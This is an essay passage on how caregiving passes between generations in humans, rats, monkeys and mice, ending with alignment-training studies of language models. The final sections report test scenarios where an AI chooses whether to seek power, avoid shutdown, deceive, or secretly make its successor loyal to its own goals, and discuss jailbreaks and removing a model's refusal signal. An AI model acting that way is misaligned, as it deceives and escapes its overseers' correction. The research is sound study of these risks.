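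However, time together doesn't neatly explain the difference between mothers and fathers. In the 1995 data, mothers' representations predicted their children's attachment better than fathers' did (.50 compared with .37). Yet fathers' representations predicted their own sensitivity slightly better than mothers' representations predicted theirs. If representations affected attachment mainly through sensitivity, we would expect fathers' representations to predict attachment better too. The attachment figure for fathers comes from only four samples, so the comparison may not hold up.

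Children also differ in how much a parent's sensitivity matters to their attachment. In *Differential Susceptibility in the Intergenerational Transmission of Secure Base Script Knowledge?*, Runze, Witte and colleagues (2025) observed parents in 239 Dutch families and assessed the children's attachment at age nine. Among children temperamentally prone to discomfort, those with less sensitive parents were less securely attached. The parent's sensitivity made no detectable difference for easygoing children.

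Differences like these can mean that a weak average hides a strong effect in some children, but they don't automatically explain the gap. If sensitivity matters twice as much for half of the children and not at all for the rest, the average route through sensitivity is unchanged. It grows only if both steps in the route are strong in the same families. If both correlations were about .6 in half of families and close to zero in the other half, the averages would still match the 1995 figures, but the route through sensitivity would be .18, not .11. Even in this extreme case, most of the original .47 would remain unexplained.

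### Shared genes

Parents and children might also resemble each other because they share genes. For example, a placid temperament could help a mother talk calmly about her childhood and help her baby settle when she comes back into the room.

Twins allow researchers to separate some of these influences. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the children's genes are probably affecting how parents treat them. *Parenting as a Reaction Evoked by Children's Genotype* (Avinun and Knafo, 2014) pooled 32 twin studies of parenting and traced 23% of the variation in parenting to the child's genes, 43% to the environment that twins share and 34% to the environment that they don't. An irritable baby can make a patient parent short-tempered, so some of the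 apparent effect of parents on children is actually an effect of children on parents.

The 43% covers everything that leads a parent to treat both twins alike, including the parent's own genes, so it doesn't separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes. Studies of parents who are themselves twins or adoptees confirm that parents' genes influence their parenting, though the estimates vary widely.

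Barbaro and colleagues, citing twin studies, objected that the 2016 analysis had neglected genetic evidence. They argued that the shared environment matters less for attachment as people grow older, while genes and individual experience matter more. Averaging across twin studies, they attributed 21% of the variation in attachment to genes, 20% to shared environment and 58% to individual experience, a figure that includes measurement error.

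Verhage, Schuengel and colleagues (2017), in *Failing the duck test*, replied that three of those studies concerned attachment between romantic partners, and that a fourth reused part of a sample already in the average. Without these four, the share for genes falls to 13% and the share for the environment twins have in common rises to 39%. The objection to the romantic studies is good, because how adults feel about a partner is a different matter from how a baby seeks comfort. But only five studies remain, and Verhage and colleagues themselves call this way of averaging imprecise.

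Barbaro and colleagues could still be right about age. *Attachment, Mentalizing and Trauma* reports that the largest twin study of attachment attributed 40% of the variation in security at age 15 to genes. It was the only study of adolescents in the dispute. Verhage and colleagues add that early experience can have lasting effects that later twin studies barely detect. In their example, the shared environment determines half of the variation in children's exposure to cigarette smoke, and exposure correlates at .30 with lung function later in life. The shared exposure would add only .5 × .30², or about .05, to the correlation between twins' lung function.

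These figures allow a rough estimate of how much genes could contribute to the link between parents and children. The estimate assumes that infants' attachment is 13% heritable, that adults' representations are 40% heritable, like attachment at 15, and that exactly the same genes affect both. Because a parent passes on half of their genes, the correlation would then be ½ × √(.13 × .40), or about .11. That is roughly a third of the .31 link, and about as much as sensitivity contributes. It is probably too high, since the genes that affect a baby's reaction to a reunion are unlikely to be exactly the same as those that affect how an adult tells a story.

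Adoption and fostering provide a more direct test, because the parent and child don't share genes. Early studies found that foster mothers' representations matched the attachment of the infants in their care, which suggested that shared genes were not needed. Later results were mixed, and *Narrowing the transmission gap* found that the strength of the link depended on whether parent and child were biologically related. Foster children may also have lived through neglect or several moves before the placement, so genes are not the only difference. Animal researchers can control for this better by cross-fostering newborns. The kibbutz comparison is hard to explain by genes alone, because sleeping arrangements don't change a baby's genes.

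Del Giudice and Haltigan suggested a more specific genetic explanation, that more intelligent parents give more coherent interviews and have more intelligent children, who do better on attachment tests. Runze, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational transmission of attachment*, tested this with scores that add up many small DNA differences associated with intelligence. Neither the parents' scores nor the children's predicted attachment. But these scores account for at most 7% of the differences in intelligence. Parents' and children's attachment were also almost uncorrelated in this sample (.02), so there was hardly any link for intelligence to explain.

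No single candidate comes close to explaining the whole gap. Measurement error and shared genes could each plausibly explain a sizeable part, and a broader view of parenting could explain some of the rest. VU Amsterdam's *Research on attachment within families* describes a project that has combined data from more than 60 studies, but states that researchers still know little about the mechanisms.

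### Good care after a bad childhood

The passing on of caregiving starts with how parents now think about their childhoods, which helps explain how some people who received poor care come to give good care. The Adult Attachment Interview asks parents for five adjectives that describe their relationship with each of their own parents, and then for memories that support them. Raters score whether the account is truthful, relevant and coherent, so a clear account of a frightening mother can score as secure-autonomous, while a claim of a perfect childhood from someone who cannot remember any of it probably won't.

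The interview results are only weakly associated with questionnaires about the parenting people received. On this account, a bad childhood harms later caregiving most when it leaves someone avoiding the subject or preoccupied with it. John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, suggested that a good relationship with a partner or therapist can help a person rebuild their view of the past. They could then respond to a crying baby without defending themselves against what the crying brings back.

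This explanation is plausible, but the interview can't establish that anyone recovered this way, because it relies on the person's memory for both the hardship and their present view of it. Someone who clearly describes a harsh father may also have had a devoted grandmother who made the difference at the time.

It is also unclear what these parents do differently. *Identifying Risk and Resilience Factors in the Intergenerational Cycle of Maltreatment* reports on a group of mothers, some of whom had been maltreated as children. The mothers' attachment representations predicted their children's attachment, but observed disruptive behaviour, such as frightening the child, did not explain the connection. The researchers had measured disruptive behaviour because ordinary ratings of sensitivity explain little about the most troubled attachments.

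### Training parents to be sensitive

Correlations can't show that sensitivity makes children secure, but randomized trials can test whether a programme that teaches parents sensitivity makes their children secure. The best-studied programme uses video feedback. A visitor films the parent and child at home, then watches the film with the parent, points out signals that are easy to miss, describes the child's point of view and picks out moments when the parent responded well. For parents of toddlers and preschoolers, the visits also cover how to set limits without a fight. The programme usually takes about six visits.

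*Improving parenting, child attachment, and externalizing behaviors* (Van IJzendoorn, Schuengel and colleagues, 2022) combines results from 25 randomized trials involving more than 2,000 parents and caregivers. Training improved parenting behaviour, with an effect equivalent to a correlation of .18, or .11 after correcting for missing unfavourable results. It also made children's attachment more secure (.23 across 11 trials), but had no clear effect on aggression and other disruptive behaviour (.07).

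Because parents were randomly assigned to the training, differences in genes or childhoods can't easily explain these effects. Adults can learn to give better care in a few weeks, and their children benefit. But the numbers don't fit the standard chain well. If training worked only by raising measured sensitivity, its effect on attachment should be about .18 × .25, or less than .05. The reported effect is about five times as large.

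This has several possible explanations. The training may change things that raters don't score, and putting a child's side into words is practice in mentalization. Sensitivity may also have a stronger effect than short observations suggest. Or the .23 may be too high. Two of the programme's developers worked on the analysis and had co-written the papers on almost half of the trials, although trials without the developers did not have significantly different results. Only seven of the 25 trials were large enough to reliably detect an effect of the expected size. An earlier review of video feedback by O'Hara and colleagues found a similar improvement in sensitivity but little evidence of any effect on attachment, based on four studies.

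Trials in which parents became more sensitive tended to have larger effects on attachment, with a correlation of .48. With only 11 trials, this could easily be chance. So we have fairly good evidence that the programme works, but not that it works by making parents more sensitive. We also can't tell from the trials whether the children went on to treat other people better.

### What behaviour leaves out

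Visible caregiving behaviour, at least as researchers have measured it, accounts for only part of what passes between generations. The unexplained part, called the transmission gap, does not by itself show that a language model trained on examples of care must miss the same part, even though those examples mostly describe what carers do and say. Some of the gap may come from measurement error or shared genes, rather than from anything a child learns that a model would miss. Another part may be how parents think about their children, and writing can describe thoughts that a camera can't record. For example, a mother who watches her son struggle with his shoelaces might look indifferent on film, but a novelist can tell us that she saw his frustration and waited because he wanted to do it himself.

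## Can animals learn to care by being cared for, or by watching?

Animals can learn some kinds of care by being cared for and by watching. Female rats and monkeys tend to treat their young the way the mother who raised them treated them, even if she was a foster mother. Female mice that have never had young can learn to rescue stray pups by watching a mother do it. These experiments avoid a problem in the human research, where children usually get their genes and upbringing from the same people.

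### Moving newborns between mothers

Meaney (2001), in *Maternal Care, Gene Expression, and the Transmission of Individual Differences*, uses the example of a depressed mother to show why genetic and parental influences are hard to separate. Her child inherits a genetic risk of depression and also grows up with a depressed parent. When both influences act in the same direction, adding the parent's behaviour to a statistical model that already includes the genes barely improves its predictions, even if the behaviour matters a great deal. Twin studies separate the two influences only indirectly.

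Meaney's animal example is BALB/c, a timid strain of mice. BALB/c pups grow up less fearful when researchers give them to mothers of another strain, C57, which lick their pups about twice as often as BALB/c mothers do. The mother therefore influences how fearful a pup becomes, even though the pup's strain alone seems enough to predict it.

Moving newborns to unrelated mothers is called cross-fostering. Researchers decide which mother raises each newborn, which nobody could do with human babies. In *Long-Term Effects of Adverse Maternal Care on Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal (HPA) Axis Function*, researchers randomly assigned newborn macaques to foster mothers on the first day of life. If the grown animals behave like the mother who raised them, upbringing made the difference. A resemblance to their birth mother could be due to genes or conditions in the womb, which cross-fostering can't separate.

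Animal studies also produce results much sooner. A rat can have pups of her own about four months after she is born, whereas following people from childhood to parenthood takes decades.

### Licking in rats

Mother rats differ in how often they lick and groom their pups. *Epigenetic mechanisms and the transgenerational effects of maternal care* (Champagne, 2008) explains that licking stimulates the pups, affects their temperature, and lets the mother recover salt and water. Licking is a useful measure of maternal care, but it doesn't show whether a rat is concerned for her pups.

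Meaney's laboratory watched mothers for the first eight days after birth and classed those that licked at least one standard deviation more than average as high-licking and those that licked at least one standard deviation less as low-licking. The two groups spent equal time in contact with their pups, and the pups weighed the same at weaning, so the low-licking mothers were not neglectful. The differences were also stable across litters, with a correlation of .84 between how much a mother licked her first litter and how much she licked her second.

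Daughters of high-licking rat mothers grow up to be high-licking mothers. To find out why, Francis, Meaney and colleagues swapped pups between high-licking and low-licking mothers in an experiment published in 1999. They moved no more than two of the 12 pups into or out of any litter, because exchanging whole litters changes how the mothers behave. Daughters born to low-licking mothers but raised by high-licking ones licked their own pups as much as ordinary high-licking mothers did. Daughters born to high-licking mothers but raised by low-licking ones licked much less. The animals' fearfulness in unfamiliar places also depended on which kind of mother had raised them.

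In another experiment, the researchers left the pups with their own mothers but got low-licking mothers to lick more by removing the pups for a few minutes each day. The female pups grew up to lick their own young as much as females from high-licking families did. Removing the pups could also have affected them directly, so this experiment is less conclusive than the exchange of pups, but the results of the two are consistent.

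A good upbringing can improve mothering even in animals with a genetic disadvantage. *Impaired Maternal Behavior in Usp46 Mutant Mice* describes a strain of mutant mice whose females are poor mothers. Mutants raised by normal mothers spent more time nursing and retrieved their first pup sooner than mutants raised within their own strain.

### Touch without an example

A daughter raised by a high-licking mother might lick her own pups because she remembers what her mother did, or because being licked changed how her brain developed. Gonzalez, Lovic and colleagues (2001) offer some evidence in *Intergenerational effects of complete maternal deprivation and replacement stimulation on maternal behavior*. They raised female rats without a mother from the fourth to the twentieth day of life, and gave some very little touch resembling licking and others a lot.

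As mothers, the rats from these groups retrieved fewer pups than normally raised rats did, and licked and crouched over their pups less. They spent more time digging and chasing their own tails. Most of the difference came from the rats that had received little touch. Rats that had received a lot of touch fell between the little-touched and normally raised rats, and did not differ reliably from either group. Touch therefore seems to replace part of what a mother provides, even with no mother to copy, but the in-between result doesn't show how large that part is.

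Almost everyone in the human studies had received basic care, but these rats had lost nearly all maternal care. That loss did lasting damage to their own mothering, and their daughters later mothered in the same impaired way. But the rats still did some mothering, and they raised those daughters to adulthood.

Champagne describes how licking could have its effect through the medial preoptic area, a part of the brain that rats need for maternal behaviour. Pups that are licked less end up with more methyl groups, small chemical tags that can silence a gene, on the gene for an oestrogen receptor there, so they make fewer of these receptors. Oestrogen rises late in pregnancy and normally increases the number of receptors for oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth and breastfeeding. In a mother who was licked less as a pup, the rise has less effect, so she has fewer oxytocin receptors and licks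 her own pups less.

Cross-fostering supports the early part of this account, because the number of oestrogen receptors in fostered daughters depended on the mother who raised them. A drug that blocks oxytocin receptors reduced licking in high-licking mothers and had almost no effect on low-licking ones. Champagne treats the link through late-pregnancy hormones as a hypothesis.

In *Intergenerational transmission of alloparental behavior and oxytocin and vasopressin receptor distribution*, researchers exchanged newborn prairie voles between parents and tested them at weaning with pups that were not their own. How well the young voles looked after these pups depended on the parents who had raised them. But females' receptors for oxytocin and a related hormone, vasopressin, tended to resemble those of their genetic mothers, and males' receptors those of their genetic fathers. So at least in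 voles, foster parents can pass on caring behavior without passing on their receptor pattern. Their upbringing also affected how the voles treated another vole's young before they had any of their own, so the effect goes a little beyond repeating a parent's role.

### Abuse in monkeys

*Maternal Care Patterns and Behavioral Development of Rhesus Macaque Abused Infants* (McCormack, Sanchez and colleagues, 2006) reports that in large captive groups of macaques, mothers physically abuse 5–10% of the infants born each year. Abusive mothers drag infants by the tail or leg, crush them against the ground or throw them. Most mothers never do any of this, so observers can easily identify those who do.

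Maestripieri (2005), in *Early experience affects the intergenerational transmission of infant abuse in rhesus monkeys*, moved newborn females between abusive and nonabusive mothers and followed them until they had their first infants. Of the 16 females raised by abusive mothers, nine abused their firstborn. None of the females raised by nonabusive mothers did. Science News' *Mother Knows Worst* reports that four of the eight females born to nonabusive mothers but raised by abusive ones became abusive, compared with five of the eight raised by their own abusive mothers. It also reports that six of the 15 females raised by nonabusive mothers were born to abusive ones.

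If upbringing made no difference, the chance that all nine abusers would be among the 16 would be less than 1 in 1,700. The evidence that genes made no difference is much weaker, because it depends mainly on those six fostered females. Even if each of them had a one-in-five chance of becoming abusive, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none of them did.

Seven of the 16 did not become abusive, so an abusive upbringing did not always lead to abuse, even among monkeys living in the same kind of compound. The proportion that became abusive (56%) was higher than the 42% in the pooled human studies, but with only 16 animals, the difference could be due to chance.

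These infants also experienced more than abuse. McCormack and colleagues compared ten abusive mothers with ten others and found that the abusive ones pushed their infants away more than four times as often. They also spent less time holding them belly to belly in the first three months. An infant fostered by an abusive mother experienced all of this together, so we can't tell which part affected her later mothering.

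Maestripieri left open whether the daughters had copied their mothers or the abuse had changed how their bodies responded to stress. Later findings in *Mechanisms underlying the intergenerational transmission of infant abuse in nonhuman primates* (Maestripieri, 2011) favour a bodily change. Among abused females, those who became abusive had lower levels of a breakdown product of serotonin, a brain chemical linked to impulsive aggression, than those who did not. But families also tended to differ in the physical ways they abused their infants, as we would expect if daughters copied particular actions, so both explanations could be true.

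An infant might learn to be violent from a violent mother without learning to be gentle from a gentle one, so these findings don't show that good care passes on in the same way. *Genetic and environmental factors in the intergenerational transmission of maternal care* (Kinnally, Ceniceros and Martinez, 2018) examined ordinary mothering in 21 rhesus females raised by their birth mothers and six raised by foster mothers. The researchers recorded how each infant's mother treated her for 12 weeks, then watched the daughter with her own newborn four to five years later. Protective mothers tended to have protective daughters in both groups. The patterns for sensitivity and aggressiveness differed between the groups, which suggests that genes and upbringing affect different parts of mothering to different degrees.

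This result is preliminary. With six animals, a correlation has to exceed about .81 to be statistically significant, so we could learn very little from the lack of a clear link among the fostered females. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that care passes on as a single trait. A daughter might become as protective as her foster mother without becoming as good at reading an infant's signals.

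Some researchers doubt that we can learn much about people from monkeys. The primatologist William Mason, quoted in Science News, thinks that monkeys' social behaviour is seldom analogous to ours. The psychologists Gilbert Gottlieb and Robert Lickliter argued that monkey models offer at best "food for thought" about child abuse. Their objection is a stronger reason not to apply the abuse rates to people than it is to doubt the basic finding that upbringing can transmit a way of mothering in a primate.

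### Mice that watched

The fostered animals all experienced care, or its absence, directly. A language model mostly observes care, so an animal that only watches is a closer comparison. *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour* (Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues, 2021) studied learning by watching in female mice that had never mated or met pups. When a pup strays from the nest, it makes ultrasonic distress calls, and a mother picks it up and carries it back. Inexperienced virgins usually ignore the pup. Before the experiment began, the researchers excluded the roughly 5% that retrieved or attacked pups.

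They first housed 14 virgins with a mother and her litter and filmed them around the clock. On the second day, the virgins began to retrieve pups reliably, meaning at least twice in ten trials. Ten other virgins, housed with pups but no mother, took longer. The mothers seemed to play an active part. When a virgin left the nest, the mother often chased her back to it, and the more often a mother chased a virgin back, the more pups that virgin tended to retrieve at the end of the first day (r = .75). But the virgins could have been learning from the chasing, from contact with the pups or from watching the mother.

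To test watching alone, the researchers put other virgins in an arena with a mother, removed one pup at a time from the nest and let the mother bring it back. Some virgins were behind a clear barrier, which prevented contact, and others were behind an opaque one. Each virgin was present for ten retrievals a day over four days, and about half an hour after each session the researchers tested her without the mother. Twelve of the 19 behind the clear barrier learned to retrieve, compared with two of the 18 behind the opaque one. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 500 tries. Virgins with no barrier did about as well as those behind the clear one.

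| Condition in the experiments by Carcea and colleagues | Virgins that learned |
|---|---|
| No barrier | 11 of 15 |
| Clear barrier | 12 of 19 |
| Opaque barrier | 2 of 18 |
| Clear barrier, no oxytocin receptors | 3 of 10 |
| Clear barrier, oxytocin receptors blocked in the left auditory cortex | 2 of 10 |
| Clear barrier, salt water instead of the blocking drug | 7 of 9 |
| Opaque barrier, visual pathway to the oxytocin area stimulated | 4 of 5 |
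| Opaque barrier, controls for that stimulation | 1 of 6 |
| Opaque barrier, oxytocin fibres in the auditory cortex stimulated | 4 of 4 |
| Opaque barrier, controls for that stimulation | 2 of 4 |

### From seeing to hearing

The experiments with oxytocin suggest how watching had this effect. When the virgin sees a mother retrieve a pup, cells become active in the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain. These cells connect to oxytocin-producing cells in the hypothalamus, some of which extend to the left auditory cortex, where the brain processes pups' calls. Oxytocin released there while a pup is calling strengthens the brain's response to the calls. After enough repetitions, the virgin fetches a pup when it calls.

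If this is right, the virgin becomes more responsive to a signal that a pup needs help, as a caring disposition requires, rather than only memorizing the mother's movements.

The researchers interfered with several steps of this chain to test them. When they blocked oxytocin receptors in the auditory cortex, two of ten virgins learned, compared with seven of nine without the block. Stimulating the visual pathway with light allowed four of five virgins to learn behind an opaque barrier, as if the stimulation had replaced the missing view. In *Optopharmacological tools for precise spatiotemporal control of oxytocin signaling*, researchers used light to release oxytocin in the auditory cortex of virgins living with a mother and pups. Within 12 hours, these virgins were retrieving more than virgins in which the oxytocin remained inactive.

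The evidence for some steps is weak. Three of ten virgins born without oxytocin receptors learned through the clear barrier, compared with 12 of 19 in the comparison group, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The experiment that blocked the receptors is better evidence. The oxytocin area became more active during demonstrations only in virgins that later learned, but this result comes from three learners and five non-learners. In the test that stimulated oxytocin fibres in the auditory cortex, two of the four controls learned anyway.

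Carcea and colleagues did not assign the mice to conditions at random, although the people scoring behaviour did not know each mouse's group. Their criterion for learning in the barrier experiments was also lenient, since a virgin passed if she retrieved a single pup in four days of tests. The comparison between clear and opaque barriers holds up despite these limits, but the details of the circuit need larger studies.

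### What the virgins already had

The demonstrations taught a caring act to animals whose brains were already prepared for it. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reviews evidence that mothers, fathers and animals without young share a core network for parenting. Damage to its hub, the medial preoptic area, stops female rats from retrieving and grooming pups without seriously affecting their movement. In mice, activating one group of cells there makes both sexes groom pups. The network also connects to the brain's reward system, and female rats will press a lever to get access to pups.

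Some caring behaviour appears without any example to learn from. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups. When researchers disable the vomeronasal organ, which detects chemical signals on contact, these males stop attacking and start caring for the pups.

Virgin female mice can also improve through practice. In *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice*, virgins took an average of 402 seconds to retrieve all the pups in their first test and 73 seconds in their third, two days later. Mothers took 67 seconds in their first test. Watching a mother is therefore one of several ways to bring out retrieval, and is probably not the source of the whole behaviour.

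We also don't know how far the lesson extended. Returning a pup to the nest is one act in one familiar kind of emergency. Carcea and colleagues did not test whether virgins that had only watched would groom a sick adult or leave food to answer a call. The virgins may therefore have learned only a narrow skill, even if they learned it by becoming more sensitive to distress.

A language model doesn't start training with a parenting network or oxytocin, and some researchers argue that its lack of inborn social drives prevents it from learning to care. The mouse experiments can't establish this, because they show what helps a mouse brain learn from a demonstration, and a language model changes its connections differently. Something else might help a model learn from examples of care, or it might not need that help.

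In mice, oxytocin seems to matter more for learning to retrieve pups than for continuing to do it. When Carcea and colleagues silenced the oxytocin cells of virgin mice living with a mother and pups, the virgins took longer to start retrieving. Silencing the cells after virgins had started had little effect. Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell (2024), in *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell are necessary for the onset*, also connect oxytocin with the start of mothering, and note that mice without oxytocin receptors abandon their first litters. If a model needs a counterpart to oxytocin, it may need it only while learning.

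## What does a model learn from text that shows care?

A language model learns to portray caring people from text that shows care, but it learns to portray other kinds of people too, because it is trained to predict the next word whether or not the text is kind. Developers can influence which character the model plays as an assistant by adding selected documents to its training text. The main experiments with this method tested safety, honesty and other values, mostly with multiple-choice questions. They are therefore better evidence that the method works than that it produces care.

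### Predicting kind and unkind people

Suppose a thousand novels contain a scene in which an old man drops his shopping. In 700 of them a passer-by helps him, and in 300 she laughs. During pretraining, the model gives each possible next word a probability, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A model that overestimates how often people help, giving "helps" 99% and "laughs" 1%, has an average penalty of about 1.39. A model that gives them 70% and 30% has an average penalty of about 0.61, the lowest possible for any fixed guess. Training therefore pushes the model to predict cruelty as often as it occurs in the text.

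The model can predict more accurately than by making the same guess every time if it infers what sort of person the passer-by is. If she snapped at a waiter two pages earlier, she is more likely to laugh. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in this way during pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

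Pretraining also seems to teach models to recognise feelings. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could use a model's internal activity to detect the emotion in a passage equally well before and after assistant training. But a model could recognise distress without caring about it, as a swindler can.

### A mixture of characters

We can write the model's choice of reply as a mixture over personas:

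p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the context, y is the reply and z is the persona. To find the probability of a reply, we take its probability under each persona, multiply it by how likely that persona is in this context, and add up the results. *R²A* (2026) uses a similar division between selecting a persona and acting it out, without assuming that the model has a separate part for each. The formula holds for any way of sorting speakers into types, so it isn't evidence that models have personas. The further claim that a few stable characters account for much of what a model does could be wrong.

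As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a worried person writes to an assistant, and the model puts 80% probability on a caring persona and 20% on a callous one. The caring persona would write a comforting reply 90% of the time and the callous one 10% of the time. The chance of a comforting reply is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.

Now the person adds two hostile lines. Suppose each line is four times as likely to appear in the model's training text in a conversation with a callous speaker as in one with a caring speaker. The odds in favour of the caring persona start at 4 to 1. The first line cuts them to 1 to 1 and the second to 1 to 4, which puts the caring persona at 20%. The chance of comfort falls to .2 × .9 + .8 × .1, or 26%. The caring persona would still reply as kindly as before, but the model is now less likely to play it.

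The same arithmetic can also help users. *PICLe* (2024) describes a method that chooses examples for a prompt by how much they raise the probability of a desired persona.

### Making care the assistant's own

Care belongs to the assistant only if the model keeps the caring persona whenever it speaks as the assistant, even when the context suggests a different one. One approach is to make the caring persona much more likely at the start. If its probability started at 99.9%, it would still be about 98% after the two hostile lines. After five such lines it would be just under 50%, so a persistent user could still bring out the callous persona.

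A better approach is to train the model not to treat a user's hostility as evidence about the assistant's character. In novels, people often speak harshly to harsh people, so a hostile line suggests that the character who replies is harsh too. If post-training shows the same patient assistant answering both rude and polite users, rudeness no longer suggests a harsh assistant, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many insults the user sends.

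A model that learns to care can still portray other characters. For example, a caring assistant can write a convincing murderer for a novelist. If she mentions that she has not eaten for two days, the assistant should still notice, even while writing the murderer's speech.

None of this helps if the caring persona is itself shallow. A model could learn a character from its training text who always says soothing things and never does anything inconvenient. If the model played that character in every conversation, it would be imitating care consistently, but only on the surface. Training therefore has to shape both which persona the model selects and what that persona does.

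### Documents about good and bad AIs

Fiction and news describe many AIs that lie or seize power, so a model trained on them might predict that an AI assistant will do the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

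The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and a second on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two others on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other. They were written as research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction, and explained why the AI had not taken the other course.

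The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The misaligned choice would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals. The synthetic text included thousands of documents matching each of 2,671 scenarios, but none matching the other 1,503, which were drawn from textbooks.

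| Text the model read | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios without | After post-training, scenarios with matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column shows results after all four models received the same post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs still led the model trained only on ordinary text by 25 percentage points.

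The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But models given these documents only late in pretraining still chose the misaligned action about 42% of the time after post-training. It is therefore reasonable to warn against filling training text with badly behaved AIs, though the timing of such documents seems to matter as well as their number.

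The fall from 45% to 9% is large, but the test was close to the training. The documents had already described what an AI does in most of the scenarios, and the textbook scenarios covered similar risks. The test also measures what a model expects an AI assistant to choose, which in the mixture formula depends mostly on which persona the word "AI" selects. It doesn't show what the model would do if it had tools and a chance to take the misaligned action. An older open model of similar size, OLMo-2 7B, chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time with the same instruction. Its training differed in many ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can get a low score without special documents.

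The documents also had little effect on the model's wider character. On a questionnaire about five broad traits, including agreeableness, the models barely differed. Before post-training, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy than the ordinary model, but post-training removed most of that difference. We would expect larger differences if the documents had made the model kinder in general.

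### A persona from the start of training

In the previous experiment, the model mostly read about AIs in the third person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) instead inserted short first-person comments, written as the assistant, into about a tenth of the documents in 500 billion tokens of pretraining text. Another model wrote the comments, following a constitution, a written list of values. Each comment came after a marker that announced the assistant and responded to the text before it, which might be a harmful forum post or a harmless recipe. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the text.

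The researchers trained five models of 3 billion parameters. One trained on the comments throughout pretraining, one only in the final stage of pretraining, and one in both periods. The other two trained without the comments, and the researchers also filtered harmful documents out of the data for one of them. All five then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant spoke in the persona's voice. Minder and colleagues call this step persona binding because it ties the persona from pretraining to the assistant that users meet.

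They used three main measures:

- **Following the constitution.** Models chose among four actions, one of which fitted the constitution. The model that had read the comments throughout chose it 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the plain model.
- **Moral dilemmas.** The same model made risky choices, such as deceiving people or seeking power, about 18 percentage points less often than the plain model and 19 points less often than the model that read the comments late.
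- **Resistance to jailbreaks.** Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model help with something harmful. All three models that had read the comments resisted them better than the other two, and reading them late worked at least as well as reading them throughout.

Much of the difference came from binding the persona to the assistant in post-training. Before post-training, the early-comment model led the plain model on the constitution test by only 52.1% to 49.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. After post-training, its lead on the dilemmas grew from 2.8 points to 18.2. When the researchers replaced the persona's replies in post-training with ordinary ones, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. The early comments seem to have given the model a character that it learned to adopt as the assistant during post-training.

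Another experiment supports this reading. For each of five articles of the constitution, the researchers repeated post-training without any of the examples that cited it. The early-comment model still cited the missing articles about 21% as often as it did after full post-training. The plain model, which had no other way to learn of them, never cited them.

The early model's lead is unlikely to come from extra practice with the comments, because the late model learned from the same ones. But the researchers trained each version only once, and in a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, early comments barely improved results on the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues think the benefit grows with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are far below the size of leading models.

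The values also held up better than the refusals. When the researchers removed the internal signal that makes a model refuse, every model became easy to jailbreak, but the early-comment models kept their lead on the other two measures. They also kept that lead after further training on chemistry texts, though this training weakened all the models' values. Mixing in a few thousand of the original safety examples restored most of what the models had lost.

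Tice and colleagues found much less benefit from starting early. After post-training, a model trained on 500 million tokens of good-AI documents at the end of pretraining did about as well as one trained on ten times as many throughout pretraining (both 9%). Perhaps a model can learn late what an AI does in familiar kinds of scenarios, but needs longer to learn values it can apply to unfamiliar ones. This is a guess, since the two teams used different documents and tests.

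Neither experiment was designed to teach care specifically. Care was one of 16 values in the dilemmas, and the early-comment models ranked truthfulness and justice highest. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. The test labels it truthfulness to report the results, and care to hide them so that patients keep the drug. Hiding them also counts as deception, so a model that picks "care" gets a worse score. The label is doubtful, since someone who cared about the patients would surely want to know whether the drug worked, but it shows that a model can score better without being more caring. The plain model also did best in one category, accepting human correction. That matters if the aim is an AI like the mother in Hinton's analogy, who protects people without taking their orders.

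### Acts, statements and reasons

Training text can show care in a scene, state that AIs care, or explain why care matters. A scene might show an assistant telling a tired nurse to check a dose before giving it. One such statement is that AI assistants look after the people they talk to. The text could also explain that tired people miss things they would normally catch, and that a mistake would harm the patient.

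The weakness of scenes is that many motives fit the same act. The assistant might have spoken up to protect the patient, to follow a rule or to protect its maker from a lawsuit. A model trained only on the scene could learn any of these motives, which would lead to different behaviour when no rule applied. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that this ambiguity matters. The researchers trained models on documents about how the models were supposed to behave, then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents came first.

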